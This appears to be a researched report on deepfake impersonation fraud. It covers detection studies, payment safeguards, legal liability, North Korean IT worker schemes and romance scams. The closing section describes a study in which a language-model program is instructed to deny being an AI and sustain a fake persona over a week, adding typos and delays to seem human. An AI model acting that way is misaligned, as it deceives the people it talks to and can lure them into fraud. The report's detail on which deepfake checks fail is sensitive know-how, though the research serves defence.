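In *GOTCHA*, Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) filmed 47 people doing eight tasks, including covering the face with a hand, sticking out the tongue and facing a flashing light. They then used three live deepfake systems to make each person impersonate the others, which produced about 56,000 fake clips. Software scored how badly each fake failed by measuring the loss of picture quality and checking whether the requested action appeared. Missing actions added three times as much to the scores as poor picture quality.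 The average score was 13% without a task and 91% when the person covered their face with a hand.

Human judges separated the real clips from the fakes with an AUC of 88.6%, compared with 80.1% for the software. But all 43 judges had seen examples of common errors and passed a test on them, so they were better prepared than most employees would be. The flashing light confused the judges and made some real people look fake.

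The researchers also built a stronger face swap, which took about three weeks to train and needed so much footage that it would mainly be useful for impersonating celebrities. It handled several tasks much better, especially covering the face, but four tasks in a row still raised its failure score to nearly 90%. A defender would therefore do better with several random tasks than with one, though the call would be longer and stranger.

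For audio, Yasur and colleagues' D-CAPTCHA system asks the caller to make a sound that voice converters handle badly. It then checks whether the response arrives in time, contains the requested sound, seems natural and matches the caller's earlier voice. It detected fake voices with 91% to 100% accuracy, depending on the task, compared with 71% when callers were given no task.

A year later, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *PITCH*, found that a newer voice converter had made six of the nine D-CAPTCHA tasks ineffective. They recorded 100 people doing 20 tasks and ran the recordings through voice cloning software. On ordinary speech, their detector's AUC was 56.0%, barely better than guessing. It rose to 88.7% with tasks such as whispering, cupping a hand over the mouth and talking over music.

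On a harder selection of clips, people were right 72.6% of the time and software 87.7%. People who saw the software's result were right 79.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 84.5% when the software's result was used for the cases people were unsure about. The researchers wanted a person to stay in control of the call, but in this test that was less accurate than using the software alone.

The newest evidence on video comes from Firc and colleagues, who used a detector that had not been trained on either of the two face swaps in their experiment. Its AUC was 87.8% while people sat still and 98.8% when the researchers averaged its scores over all the gestures. The improvement may be partly due to the extra footage, because people sat still for only two seconds and the gestures gave the detector much more video to average. The time people took to complete the gestures also helped distinguish fakes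 from genuine callers, with an AUC of 73.2%, but a slow connection could delay a genuine caller too.

### Checks that don't ask the caller to do anything

A computer screen lights the face of the person in front of it. Gerstner and Farid (2022), in *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination*, vary that light during a call and measure whether the caller's face changes as expected. A bright room would presumably weaken the effect. Some current face swaps copy the light on the impersonator's face, so the fake face might change with the screen, although a slow swap might change too late to pass.

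Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing*, display a pattern on the screen and look for its reflection in the caller's eye. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025), in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, estimate where on the screen the caller seems to be looking and check whether that gaze makes sense given what the meeting is displaying.

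These methods would suit a call with an important person, because nobody has to ask for anything odd. They require control over, or at least knowledge of, what the caller's screen displays, so they don't work on an ordinary phone call.

### Should you ask the caller to turn their head?

In its June 2024 reply to legislators, the Hong Kong government repeated police advice to ask a caller to turn their head up, down, left or right, and to watch for anything abnormal. If the Arup call was a recording, as police believe, the people on screen could not have followed such a request, although the fraudsters might have blamed a poor connection.

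Head turns are a much weaker test of a live fake. In the GOTCHA experiment, two of the three systems reproduced the movement about 98% of the time. Head movement raised the failure score less than any other task, to an average of 26.5%. The software counted any turn of more than ten degrees in each direction, so larger turns might have caused more errors.

In Firc and colleagues' sessions, the detector's AUC rose from 84.7% to 92.7% for one face swap and from 91.0% to 94.3% for the other when the person on camera turned or leaned their head, though the benefit is uncertain. The software examined every frame, so a nervous employee might notice much less.

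A failed head turn is stronger evidence that a call is fake than a successful one is that the call is genuine. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 10% chance that a call is fake, and that 80% of fakes and 95% of genuine callers would turn their heads without a visible fault. After a normal-looking turn, the chance that the call is fake drops only to about 8.6%. These percentages are assumptions, but a normal-looking turn will hardly change the chance whenever most fakes can pass.

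*What you see or hear may not be real!* (Chin, 2025) lists later, broader police tips: gestures, speaking another language, using a code word agreed in advance and confirming payment requests through several channels. Switching languages tests the operator more than the software. It might expose a criminal who doesn't speak the executive's mother tongue, but a language model would probably pass. A code word is a better test because a convincing face doesn't help an impostor know it, but it works only until an outsider learns it.

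### What a perfect check would miss

A living accomplice can pass a liveness check without faking anything, whether he is playing a lawyer, as in the alleged US scheme, or standing in for a synthetic persona, so other checks have to establish identity. NIST's list of defences against identity theft separates presentation attack detection, which confirms "the genuine presence of the applicant", from comparing the applicant with a trusted document or record. Even a perfect match doesn't show what the person is authorised to approve, and it would not have stopped the Fideuram transfers, which the real chairman ordered.

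A bank that checks a customer when the account opens learns nothing about who calls six months later. A check in the first minute of a meeting could also miss someone who takes over later. Firc and colleagues' system therefore compares the face throughout the session with the one at the start. This can reveal a change of person, but not a face that was false from the beginning.

### Can a cryptographic key identify the caller?

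With a cryptographic credential, the company doesn't have to judge a face or a voice. The executive's phone or laptop creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key and gives the company the public one. When the executive signs in, the company's system sends a new random number. The executive unlocks the device, which signs the number with the private key, and the system uses the public key to verify the signature. Someone with a perfect voice clone can't produce that signature, and replaying an old one fails because the number changes each time.

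A device-bound key never leaves the phone or laptop that created it. Passkeys, a common type of credential, can be device-bound or synced through a cloud account to the owner's other devices. Synced passkeys, which NIST has added to its guidelines, are easier to replace after someone loses a phone, but they are only as safe as the cloud account.

A signature shows that someone had the key and could unlock the device, but not whose face is on the screen. An assistant with the boss's unlocked laptop could join a meeting as the boss, and so could a thief who had taken over the account. This fraud is much harder than copying a voice from an interview, though, because the criminal has to get hold of a particular device or account.

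Verified meeting accounts apply the same idea to video calls. If the company requires participants to sign in, the meeting service can show who used a company account and who joined as a guest. The label is only as reliable as the sign-in. Arup said the criminals had not compromised its internal systems, so they would probably have appeared as outsiders in a meeting that required an Arup account. But that would have helped only if the employee knew that the finance chief always held such meetings this way. At Fideuram, the impostors used WhatsApp and a phone call, so a company meeting account would have offered no protection.

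Outside advisers are particularly hard to verify because a company can only check a key it has already linked to the right person. When a lawyer first appears in the middle of a deal, the company has no such link and would have to contact the law firm independently to create one.

Signing in to a meeting doesn't approve a payment. In *What proof of human presence must mean*, Gervais (2026) argues that when AI agents ask people for approval, a check has to link deliberate approval to a specific action. The same applies when a criminal impersonates an executive. If the executive's device signed the amount and the receiving account, the criminal could not use that signature for a different transfer, but the executive could still be deceived into signing a fraudulent one.

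### Who can insist on a check?

A bank can refuse to open an account until the customer completes a liveness check. The customer expects the check, and a machine usually gives the instructions, so nobody has to accuse the customer of being fake. NIST also requires organisations that check identities to give people a way to complain and get errors corrected, which matters when a system rejects one genuine user in nine.

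An employee on a call with a supposed chief financial officer has far less power to insist on a check. The employee may have to interrupt a superior and imply that the person is a criminal, and the superior can refuse. A refusal proves little, because a real executive who is busy might also decline to whisper through a cupped hand. In the GOTCHA study, 25 participants rated how willing they would be to do various tasks in an online meeting. Head turns rated near the top and the flashing light at the bottom. But head turns also revealed the least to the software, so the easiest request to make may not be the most useful.

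A company can make this less awkward by requiring the same check on every call about a large payment, including calls from the chief executive. The employee could then explain that the rule requires it. For ordinary business meetings, the GOTCHA paper suggests that a machine could judge the responses and delete them afterwards, which may make the request feel less personal.

A company rule is less useful to a public official courted by someone who claims to represent a foreign investor. The official can't enrol the visitor's device in advance or make them follow staff rules, and may worry about offending someone who could bring jobs or money. A ministry could require verified accounts for all outside meetings, but an investor with a real company account would pass even if the company existed only on paper.

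## Which payment procedures stop an impersonator?

A callback would probably have stopped most of the frauds described so far, provided the employee called the person who had supposedly made the request. Approval by a second person helps much less if that person relies on the first employee's judgment. If both checks fail, reporting the fraud to the bank quickly can still save the money, but the company is usually legally responsible for any remaining loss.

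### Attempts that failed

In July 2024, an executive at Ferrari received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. They mentioned a big acquisition and a non-disclosure agreement that the executive would soon have to sign. Lepido (2024), in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, reports that the executive then took a call from someone with a convincing copy of Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said that the deal required a currency hedge, and that he was using an unfamiliar number because the deal was confidential. The executive noticed a slightly mechanical intonation. He apologised and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

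Lepido's account comes from unnamed people familiar with the call, and Ferrari declined to comment. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*, the executive noticed the odd tone during a follow-up call, so he may have already heard the cloned voice once without objecting.

Criminals impersonated Mark Read, chief executive of the advertising group WPP, in an attempted fraud made public in May 2024. They set up a WhatsApp account with his photograph and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with another senior executive. TechInformed reports that in the meeting they played a voice clone and YouTube footage of Read and posed as him in the chat window. They wanted the executive to set up a new business so that they could get money and personal details. Read told senior staff that the attempt had failed, but WPP does not appear to have explained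 publicly what gave it away.

The other two attempts of 2024 were cruder. An employee of LastPass, which makes password software, received calls, texts and at least one cloned voicemail on WhatsApp from someone posing as the chief executive. Kosak (2024) writes in *Attempted Audio Deepfake Call Targets LastPass Employee* that the unusual channel and forced urgency made the employee suspicious, so they ignored the messages and reported them. The real chief executive told IT Brew (2025) that the clone sounded only "faintly" like him. At the security company Wiz, criminals cloned the voice of the chief executive, Assaf Rappaport, from a speech and sent dozens of employees a voice message to try to get their login details. According to Shibu, in *Hackers Targeted a $12 Billion Cybersecurity Company With a Deepfake*, Rappaport is anxious about public speaking and talks differently in daily life,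 so his staff knew something was wrong.

These cases provide little evidence about payment procedures, because none reached the stage where one would apply. Companies also choose which attempts to publicise, and staff at two security companies are probably harder to fool than most. A better test is the case of a New York investment firm whose operations department stopped a $2.85 million transfer after an employee had authorised it. However, Brinsa (2026) points out in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* that the indictment doesn't explain why the department stepped in.

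### The Singapore finance director

*Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (Singapore Police Force, 2025) describes a finance director in Singapore who paid before he became suspicious in March 2025. On 24 March, someone posing as the multinational's chief financial officer contacted him on WhatsApp about a restructuring of the regional business. A supposed lawyer then called to stress secrecy, and the director signed a non-disclosure agreement.

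The impostors had scheduled a video conference for 26 March but moved it to the 25th, which left him less time to ask anyone about it. On the Zoom call he met a deepfake of the chief executive, among others. The next day he sent just over US$499,000 to a company account in Singapore that belonged to a money mule. On 27 March the impostors asked for another US$1.4 million. The request made him suspicious, so he alerted his bank, HSBC, which told the police at once. By 28 March, police in Hong Kong had frozen the US$494,000 already transferred there, and police in Singapore had seized the rest.

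The impostors might have kept the money if they had not asked for more. The 2019 fraud against the British energy firm was also exposed by a request for another payment. A company can't rely on thieves making a second request, so it needs a check that catches the fraud before the first transfer.

### Calling the right person back

Calling the executive back on a number the company already had stops an impostor, even one with a perfect voice clone, unless he has also taken over the executive's phone or changed the number in the company's records.

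Calling a number that came with the request is an obvious mistake, and it is easier to make with outside advisers because the company may have no number for them on file. Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, recommends finding the law firm's number on its own website or, in England and Wales, in the solicitors' regulator's register, and then calling the switchboard. Looking up the lawyer's name is not enough, and the employee has to ask the real lawyer whether the deal exists. According to Brinsa, the group in the alleged US scheme generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms, so a search would have confirmed that the lawyer existed.

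A callback can also fail when it reaches the right person, if that person believes the impersonator's story. In the US$36.3 million Singapore fraud of April 2026, the false chairman told the chief executive to take charge of an acquisition. The Singapore Police Force's *Operation Frontier+ III* (2026) reports that the chief executive then told his chief financial officer to arrange the money. If the chief financial officer had called back to check, the chief executive would have confirmed the order. Fideuram's finance director was in much the same position.

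The fraud ended on 17 April, when the chief executive called the real chairman. The impersonator had first called on 9 April and the transfers began on 13 April, so calling the chairman during those four days would have prevented all the transfers. The police do not mention a deepfake in this case.

### What does a second approver add?

Many companies require two people to approve a large payment. Holmes, a lawyer at Stewarts, thinks some form of two-step verification might have prevented the Arup payments. A security consultant in Construction Briefing's *How sophisticated deepfake scams aim to extract millions from construction companies* also suggests having several people verify large transactions. Whether a second approver helps depends on what that person looks at.

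In the events behind *Medidata Solutions v. Federal Insurance*, an American court case, requiring extra approvals failed to stop a theft because everyone relied on the same fake email. In 2014 an accounts employee at Medidata, a software company, received an email that seemed to come from its president about a confidential acquisition, and then a call from a supposed lawyer. She replied that she needed an email from the president and approval from two senior colleagues. The thieves sent all three of them an email in the president's name. The colleagues approved the payment, and the company lost about $4.8 million.

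Suppose an impostor asks for a €20 million transfer and the company has two checks, each of which misses one fraud in ten. The chance that the fraud passes both is the chance that it passes the first multiplied by the chance that it then passes the second. If the checks are independent, that is 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a hundred. If the second approver only asks the first whether everything is in order, any fraud that passes the first check also passes the second, so the chance is still one in ten.

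| Checks on a fraudulent €20 million request | Frauds that pass | Average loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | €20 million |
| One check | 1 in 10 | €2 million |
| Two, where the second repeats the first | 1 in 10 | €2 million |
| Two, where the second misses half of what the first missed | 1 in 20 | €1 million |
| Two independent checks | 1 in 100 | €200,000 |

The independent second check saves €1.8 million per attempted fraud. If one such request in 200 is fake, as in the earlier example about detectors, the check saves an average of €9,000 per use. If one in 20,000 is fake, it still saves an average of €90, which should cover a phone call. The second check that repeats the first saves nothing, and it may do harm if the first approver becomes careless because someone else will look.

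In practice, checks are rarely fully independent. Two approvers may trust the same forged letter, and a callback and an approval may both depend on the same altered phone list. Heaton suggests that at least one approver should not have taken the original request. That helps, but this approver also needs to confirm the deal through a different source, for example by calling headquarters while the first approver calls the law firm.

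### When secrecy forbids the check

These procedures depend on the employee feeling free to tell someone. The "Lawyer Call" script in the alleged US scheme included an answer for employees who asked whether any colleague had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Brinsa quotes the answer, attributed to the chief executive, as "answer is not yet". The script also described the company being bought as publicly listed, and mentioned insider trading to make silence seem like a legal duty.

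Rules on inside information generally allow people to share it with colleagues who need it for their work. That clearly includes anyone who has to approve the payment, so a claim that the law forbids telling them is misleading. Heaton recommends that companies state in writing that no deal skips the normal approval, however sensitive it is, since a genuine director can always tell the second approver about it.

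A company could also use its non-disclosure agreements to name people who may know about any deal, such as the treasurer and the head of the legal department. An employee could then call one of them without wondering whether it was allowed. This would not help an employee who had signed an impostor's agreement and believed it overrode the company's rules, so the company would need to tell staff in advance that no such agreement can.

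### Code words and personal questions

Heaton also recommends a code word that only the directors and the finance team know and that nobody writes in an email. It takes seconds to use and works on any channel. But the more people know it, the more likely it is to leak. An employee can also give it away by saying it before the caller does, so the caller has to say it first. Outside lawyers won't know the word, so it doesn't protect against the second half of the usual fraud.

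The Ferrari executive's question about the book was an improvised code word. The impostor could not have prepared for it, and nobody had to remember a code agreed months earlier. However, someone who had broken into Vigna's messages might have known the answer, and the employee has to think of a good question while the boss is talking. A real executive may also have forgotten which book he recommended. The employee therefore has reason to make a callback after a wrong answer and, for a payment of this size, even after a right one.

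### Checks on a new account

A rule about new accounts covers both CEO fraud, in which someone impersonates an executive, and invoice and mandate fraud, in which someone claims that a supplier's bank details have changed. Heaton cites figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, for the first half of 2026. Victims lost £3.3 million to CEO fraud, more than double the earlier figure, and £18.7 million to invoice and mandate fraud.

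Some banks compare the name the payer types with the name on the account. This check catches a payment when the names don't match, but thieves who invent an acquisition also choose the seller's name, so they can open an account to match. The Star (2026) reports that three teenagers arrested in Singapore had allegedly set up shell companies in March and April 2026 and opened company accounts for them. A scam victim in the United States sent US$2.89 million to one of the accounts that spring.

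A company's age is more informative than its name. A business worth €20 million should have filed accounts and employed people for some years, and its bank should know it. If it was registered last month, someone needs to find out why. But buyers, and sometimes sellers, set up new companies for real deals, so a recent registration isn't proof of fraud.

### Would a delay help?

Under Heaton's delay rule, a large, urgent, first-time payment waits until someone has completed the callback. A fixed wait of, say, two working days is simpler because nobody has to judge whether a request is urgent.

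Holding the money for a week would have stopped the April 2026 fraud if the chief executive had still spoken to the chairman on the 17th. The March 2025 case is less clear. The finance director became suspicious a day after paying, but only because the impostors asked for more money, and they might not have done that until the first payment arrived. A delay exposes a fraud only if somebody uses the time to check the request.

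Impostors can also avoid a threshold by splitting the money into smaller payments. The Arup employee made 15 transfers that averaged about US$1.7 million, so a delay on payments above US$2 million might have missed many of them. The threshold should apply to the total the company sends for one deal, whichever accounts receive it. Impostors can still start earlier and wait out the delay, but they then have to keep up the deception for longer, which gives the employee more chances to meet the real executive.

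### Getting the money back

In a recall, the sending bank asks the receiving bank to freeze a payment and return it. The receiving bank may need the account holder's consent or an order from the authorities, and the account may already be empty. At least for large transfers that victims report quickly, the chance of recovery is better than a consultant quoted by Construction Briefing suggests. The consultant says that stolen money is probably gone seconds after it arrives.

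| Case in Singapore | Sent | When the victim found out | Frozen or recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director, March 2025 | US$499,000 | The day after paying | All of it |
| False chairman, April 2026 | US$36.3 million | Four days after the first transfer | More than US$20.8 million |
| False supplier, April 2026 | US$6.6 million | The day after paying | All of it |

The false supplier had used an email address with two letters swapped, and the commodity trading firm learned of the fraud when the real supplier said its bank account had not changed. Hiru News reports that Singapore and Oman blocked the money through I-GRIP, an Interpol system for stopping illicit payments, including those in cryptocurrency. Singapore Police Force's *International Cooperation Leads To The Recovery Of Over Usd 6.6 Million* (2026) also credits HSBC and authorities in the United Arab Emirates.

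Authorities have also recovered larger sums. Singapore Police Force's *International Cooperation Leading To The Biggest Recovery Of Over Usd 40 Million* (2024) describes how Timor-Leste helped recover apparently most of the S$57.2 million that a commodities company had lost to an email scam that year. In another case, someone posing as a chief executive persuaded an employee of an investment banking firm to send US$6.66 million to the United States, and The Star (2024) reports that the authorities intercepted more than US$5 million.

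Police forces announce their successes, so these cases make recovery look more likely than it is. Victims of all types of scam in Singapore lost S$913.1 million in 2025, and police returned more than S$140 million, or about 15%, according to Eftsure's *Singapore's 255-person scam sweep exposes a familiar payment risk*. Most of those victims were probably not companies that could call a bank manager. The Singapore Police Force counted US$752 million in losses and US$161 million in seizures, about 21%, across the ten places that took part in the two-month police operation of spring 2026.

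### Do companies follow these procedures?

There is little good evidence about which procedures work. Surveys tend to measure how many companies have been attacked. Shibu cites one by the security company Regula in which about half of companies reported deepfake attacks in 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many of them called back to check a request. A survey about callbacks would be unreliable because finance directors will usually say that their staff follow the rules. Sending staff a harmless fake request and counting the callbacks would provide more convincing evidence.

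Advisers disagree about whether companies should focus on training staff or on payment rules. Lance Spitzner of the SANS Institute, which sells security training, told IT Brew that technology can do nothing here and "it really comes down to training". Heaton, whose consultancy helps companies write payment rules, thinks teaching staff to spot fakes is the wrong approach. Alert employees stopped at least three of the failed attempts in 2024, which seems to support Spitzner. But in experiments, training hardly improved people's ability to recognise a cloned voice, and the victims in Singapore were senior people whose jobs involved handling money.

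Training is more useful for teaching staff to follow the rule even when the boss objects. According to InformationWeek's *What CIOs Can Learn from an Attempted Deepfake Call*, the LastPass employee felt comfortable enough to tell the security team. LastPass also has a policy on which channels count as official, so an employee can ignore a WhatsApp message from the chief executive without being rude. Such a policy works only if the chief executive follows it too, because staff who receive real urgent requests from the boss by WhatsApp learn to obey an impostor's.

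### Who bears the loss?

In most of these frauds, an employee authorised to make payments told the bank to send the money, and the bank sent it. In the leading British case, *Philipp v Barclays*, fraudsters had tricked Fiona Philipp into sending £700,000 abroad. The UK Supreme Court held in July 2023 that a bank must promptly carry out a payment its customer has authorised, as DLA Piper's *Quincecare Duty Recast by the Supreme Court* (2023) explains. The court did allow her to pursue a claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recall the money, according to Travers Smith.

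An older rule, the Quincecare duty, restrains a bank from acting on an instruction from a customer's agent when it has reason to believe that the agent is defrauding the customer. Linklaters' *The Supreme Court refuses to extend Quincecare duty of care* traces the rule to *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, a High Court decision more than three decades earlier. Companies always act through agents, so the rule matters more to them than to Philipp. But a finance director who believes the deal is real isn't defrauding the company, so the company would probably have to argue that he had no authority to pay, perhaps because the bank knew that a second signature was required.

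Later British rules mainly help individuals. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and small charities for many payments that fraudsters tricked them into making. The limit was £85,000 per claim when the scheme began. The scheme excludes larger businesses and payments abroad, so it would not reimburse a large company that sent €20 million to Hong Kong.

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code has a similar effect for transfers between businesses. A payment order that the customer authorised binds the customer, even if an impostor tricked the customer into authorising it. The bank normally bears the loss from an order that nobody at the company authorised, such as one sent by a hacker. The customer bears that loss instead if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good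 faith. The receiving bank may generally rely on the account number alone, unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people.

Banks therefore have limited financial reason to question a large company's payments, and the company has to pay for most of the checks itself. Insurance may not cover the loss. Medidata's insurer refused its claim under a computer-fraud policy, arguing that nobody had hacked the company and that its own staff had sent the money. Medidata won on appeal in 2018, but American courts have decided similar disputes both ways, depending on the policy's wording. Many insurers now sell separate cover for payments that an employee was tricked into making, often with a limit far below that of the main policy. With a limit of $250,000, a company that lost €20 million would recover little more than 1%. Some policies also pay only if the employee made a callback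 first, so the company should keep a record of each callback.

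## How long have false identities been kept up over video and phone?

Most of the executive frauds described so far ended within days, but other impostors have kept up one false identity for more than a year. The longest documented cases involve North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at American companies under stolen names. Romance scammers also keep up invented identities for weeks or months. Both groups carry out most of the deception themselves and use deepfakes mainly in short video calls, if at all.

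### The false French defence minister

From 2015, fraudsters telephoned wealthy people posing as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister. They said the state secretly needed money to ransom hostages or fight terrorism, and promised to repay it. Euronews' *Gang on trial for impersonating French minister Jean-Yves Le Drian* (2020) describes letters on ministry letterhead and some Skype calls in which a man in a silicone mask of Le Drian sat at a fake official desk with French and EU flags.

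The group approached more than 150 people and organisations. It tried to get the Tunisian government to pay €19 million for four attack helicopters, according to Modern Ghana. Three victims are known to have paid. The Aga Khan, the spiritual leader of Ismaili Muslims, made five transfers totalling almost €20 million in March 2016. The Turkish businessman İnan Kıraç sent more than €40 million, and the owner of the Château Margaux wine estate sent €5.95 million. Reported totals range from €50 million to €77.5 million.

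Investigators say the people who paid in this case had only spoken to the false minister by telephone and never saw the mask, Modern Ghana reports. The Irish Times' *Aga Khan among victims of audacious French ‘scam of the century’* says the group convinced its victims by phone, by email and "on occasion" by Skype, but doesn't say which victims saw the video. If the investigators are right, the group obtained all the money using an ordinary human voice on the phone, and the case doesn't prove that criminals could repeatedly fake a minister on video without AI.

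Most targets quickly recognised the fraud. One French executive recognised it because he knew Le Drian personally. He described the victims as wealthy people with few staff around them who were less familiar with the French system. Kıraç became suspicious about sending money to a Chinese account. He asked French friends and the ambassador, but only after he had paid.

No account gives the number of calls any victim took. The Aga Khan made all his payments within a month, so the scheme, which ran for about two years, may have consisted of many fairly short deceptions.

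Police in Ukraine arrested Gilbert Chikli and Anthony Lasarevitsch in August 2017, when they were allegedly preparing to impersonate Prince Albert of Monaco. A Paris appeal court confirmed in 2020 that the two were the masterminds and set their sentences at ten and seven years, according to an AFP story in Courthouse News. It is less clear who played the minister. Chikli denied doing so, and his lawyer said the prosecution's analyses of poor phone recordings were inconclusive.

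A second group may be a better example of a long deception by video. Mediapart's *Conmen 'made €8m by impersonating French minister'* reports that three men allegedly built a replica of Le Drian's office and began calling company chiefs in September 2018. They approached about 40 executives and took €8 million from one businessman by phone, email and Skype. Israeli police arrested them the following February, allegedly while they were on a call to that businessman. The deception could have lasted up to five months, but these are police allegations, and the number of video calls is unknown.

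### North Korean IT workers

A North Korean programmer, often working from China, applies for a remote job under an American's stolen identity. The employer mails a laptop to an address in the United States. A paid host there connects it to the internet and installs software that lets the programmer control it from abroad. A home with many such machines is called a laptop farm.

One identity, "Andrew M.", was in use from about July 2022 to August 2023. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes how Matthew Knoot received laptops addressed to that name at his homes in Nashville. The conspirators reported most of the wages to the tax authorities under the real Andrew M.'s name. The arrangement ended when the FBI searched Knoot's home.

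Prosecutors have published figures for several of these schemes:

| Helpers sentenced | Companies affected | Money earned | Helpers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | More than $5 million | Nearly $700,000 among six people |
| Erick Prince | More than 64 | More than $943,000 | $89,000 for Prince |
| Matthew Knoot | At least 4 | More than $250,000 | $15,100 |
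| Three people in a case in Georgia | Not given | About $1.28 million | At least $3,450 and $4,500 for two of them |

The Wangs' scheme ran from about 2021 to October 2024 and used at least 80 stolen identities, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The Georgia figures also come from the Justice Department.

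The payments give a rough idea of how long the jobs lasted. In Prince's case, companies paid an average of less than $15,000 each, under two months' wages for a developer on $100,000 a year. In Knoot's case, the average was about $62,500, or seven and a half months' wages at the same salary. Some workers may have stayed far longer than these averages, and others may have lost the job in the first week.

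Hosts do whatever requires a person in the United States. Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm from her home, also filled in identity forms for the workers, according to Fortune (2025). Other helpers supply the names. Oleksandr Didenko sold stolen American identities that workers used to get jobs at 40 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*.

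One person may also do the talking while others do the programming. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) follows a recruit called Jasmine. McKenzie, an investigator, had talked his way into the online workspaces of the cell that recruited her. She had no technical skills, but the cell chose her for her spoken English. Her job was to attend interviews and client meetings as a "caller" while others wrote the code. Within days she had a false persona and an interview with a client's chief executive. McKenzie believes that the head of an American staffing agency placed the workers with clients and covered for them when a placement failed. The account comes from one investigator and one cell, so it doesn't show how common callers are.

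### Did the workers use live fakes?

Someone using another person's name can attend a video interview without altering his face, because the interviewer has never met the name's real owner. The Justice Department lists stolen identities, false websites and helpers in the United States as typical methods, but not live deepfakes.

An edited photograph may be enough to keep up a false identity through several video calls. The security training company KnowBe4 said in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean after four video interviews. The man on the calls matched the photograph on his application, which was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4 caught him because his new work laptop began loading malicious software as soon as he received it.

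Some evidence of live fakes comes from job interviews. In early 2025 a co-founder of the security company Vidoc published a recording of an applicant whose face appeared to be software-generated. The co-founder asked the applicant to put a hand in front of his face, and ended the call when the applicant would not. The apparent fake lasted less than one interview, and nobody has established that the applicant was North Korean.

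*North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Nisos infiltrated a cell that used AI in interviews. "AI" could mean a face swap or a chatbot that suggests answers to technical questions. None of these cases shows that a worker kept a job for months while using a generated face in regular meetings.

The scheme has continued despite the prosecutions. *US raids laptop farms used to funnel $3 million to North Korea* (Woollacott, 2026) reports raids in October 2026 over jobs in health care, retail, manufacturing and other industries. The security company Huntress has also found applicants seeking sales and marketing work, according to TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes*. Sales and marketing usually involve much more conversation than programming does, so a false identity would be harder to keep up in those jobs.

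### Romance and investment frauds

In a romance-baiting scam, a scammer befriends or courts the victim online for weeks or months and then recommends a fraudulent investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, most of them trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to take part. At one site in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and gaining their trust. Senior staff then took over to ask for money.

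Several operators may play the same persona, so they work from scripts and a fixed life story. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, which the gang chose because most men wouldn't ask detailed questions about it. Many victims first receive small "profits" that they can withdraw, so the investment seems genuine.

Most contact is in text. When a victim wants to see the person, the gang may use a face swap or a stand-in for a short call. At least three quarters of the 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards mentioned faked media, for example in brief "verification" calls. All 34 said operators used ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages. But Gressel and colleagues found no operation that had automated the whole fraud. Insiders said forced labour was still cheaper than the software.

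Hong Kong police said in October 2024 that they had arrested 27 people over a romance fraud that took about US$46 million from men across Asia. The gang courted its victims by text and used live face swaps to appear as attractive women when the men asked for video calls. It had operated for about a year before police raided its premises. In January 2025 the force announced 31 arrests over a similar fraud, with losses of about HK$34 million.

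These are the clearest cases of live fakes used within a long deception, but it is unclear how many video calls any one victim had. A man who has exchanged affectionate messages with someone for a month is also unlikely to look for blurred edges around her face during a three-minute call.

### Binance

In August 2022 Patrick Hillmann, chief communications officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, wrote that fraudsters had made a deepfake of him from his news interviews and television appearances. ForkLog's *Hackers used a deepfake in a Binance listing scam* describes a series of Zoom calls in which the fraudsters used the deepfake to offer cryptocurrency projects a listing on the exchange for a fee. Hillmann explained in Binance's *Scammers Created an AI Hologram of Me to Scam Unsuspecting Projects* that such frauds ask for a small upfront payment in return for a valuable listing.

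Hillmann learned of the fraud when projects wrote to thank him for meetings he had never attended. Malwarebytes' *Binance chief says a "sophisticated hacking team" turned him into a deepfake* (2022) points out that nobody has published footage of the calls. Hillmann did not name the projects or their losses. The messages suggest that someone impersonated him, but not that the impostor used a deepfake or met the same people more than once. On a poor connection, a man who looked a little like Hillmann might have fooled people who had never met him.

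Binance also suffered a far larger theft in late October 2026, when hackers took about $6.3 billion. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews. Interviews are a convenient pretext because the two sides don't expect to recognise each other, so an impostor doesn't need to copy anyone's face.

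Impersonators can spend months preparing without staying in contact with one person for that long. The North Korean thieves who replay stolen webcam footage had to keep each call going only until the victim installed malicious software. US authorities have now seized the group's infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026).

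### A week with a language model

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could keep up a false identity by itself. They told 22 volunteers to expect WhatsApp chats with two people for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a program built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o and instructed to deny being an AI.

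Each morning the program built a new prompt from its invented life story, the day's aims, summaries of the previous days and the last 20 messages. Another part of the system split the replies into short messages, added typos and delayed sending by up to several minutes. The program also restarted the conversation after a long silence, unless the volunteer had said goodnight.

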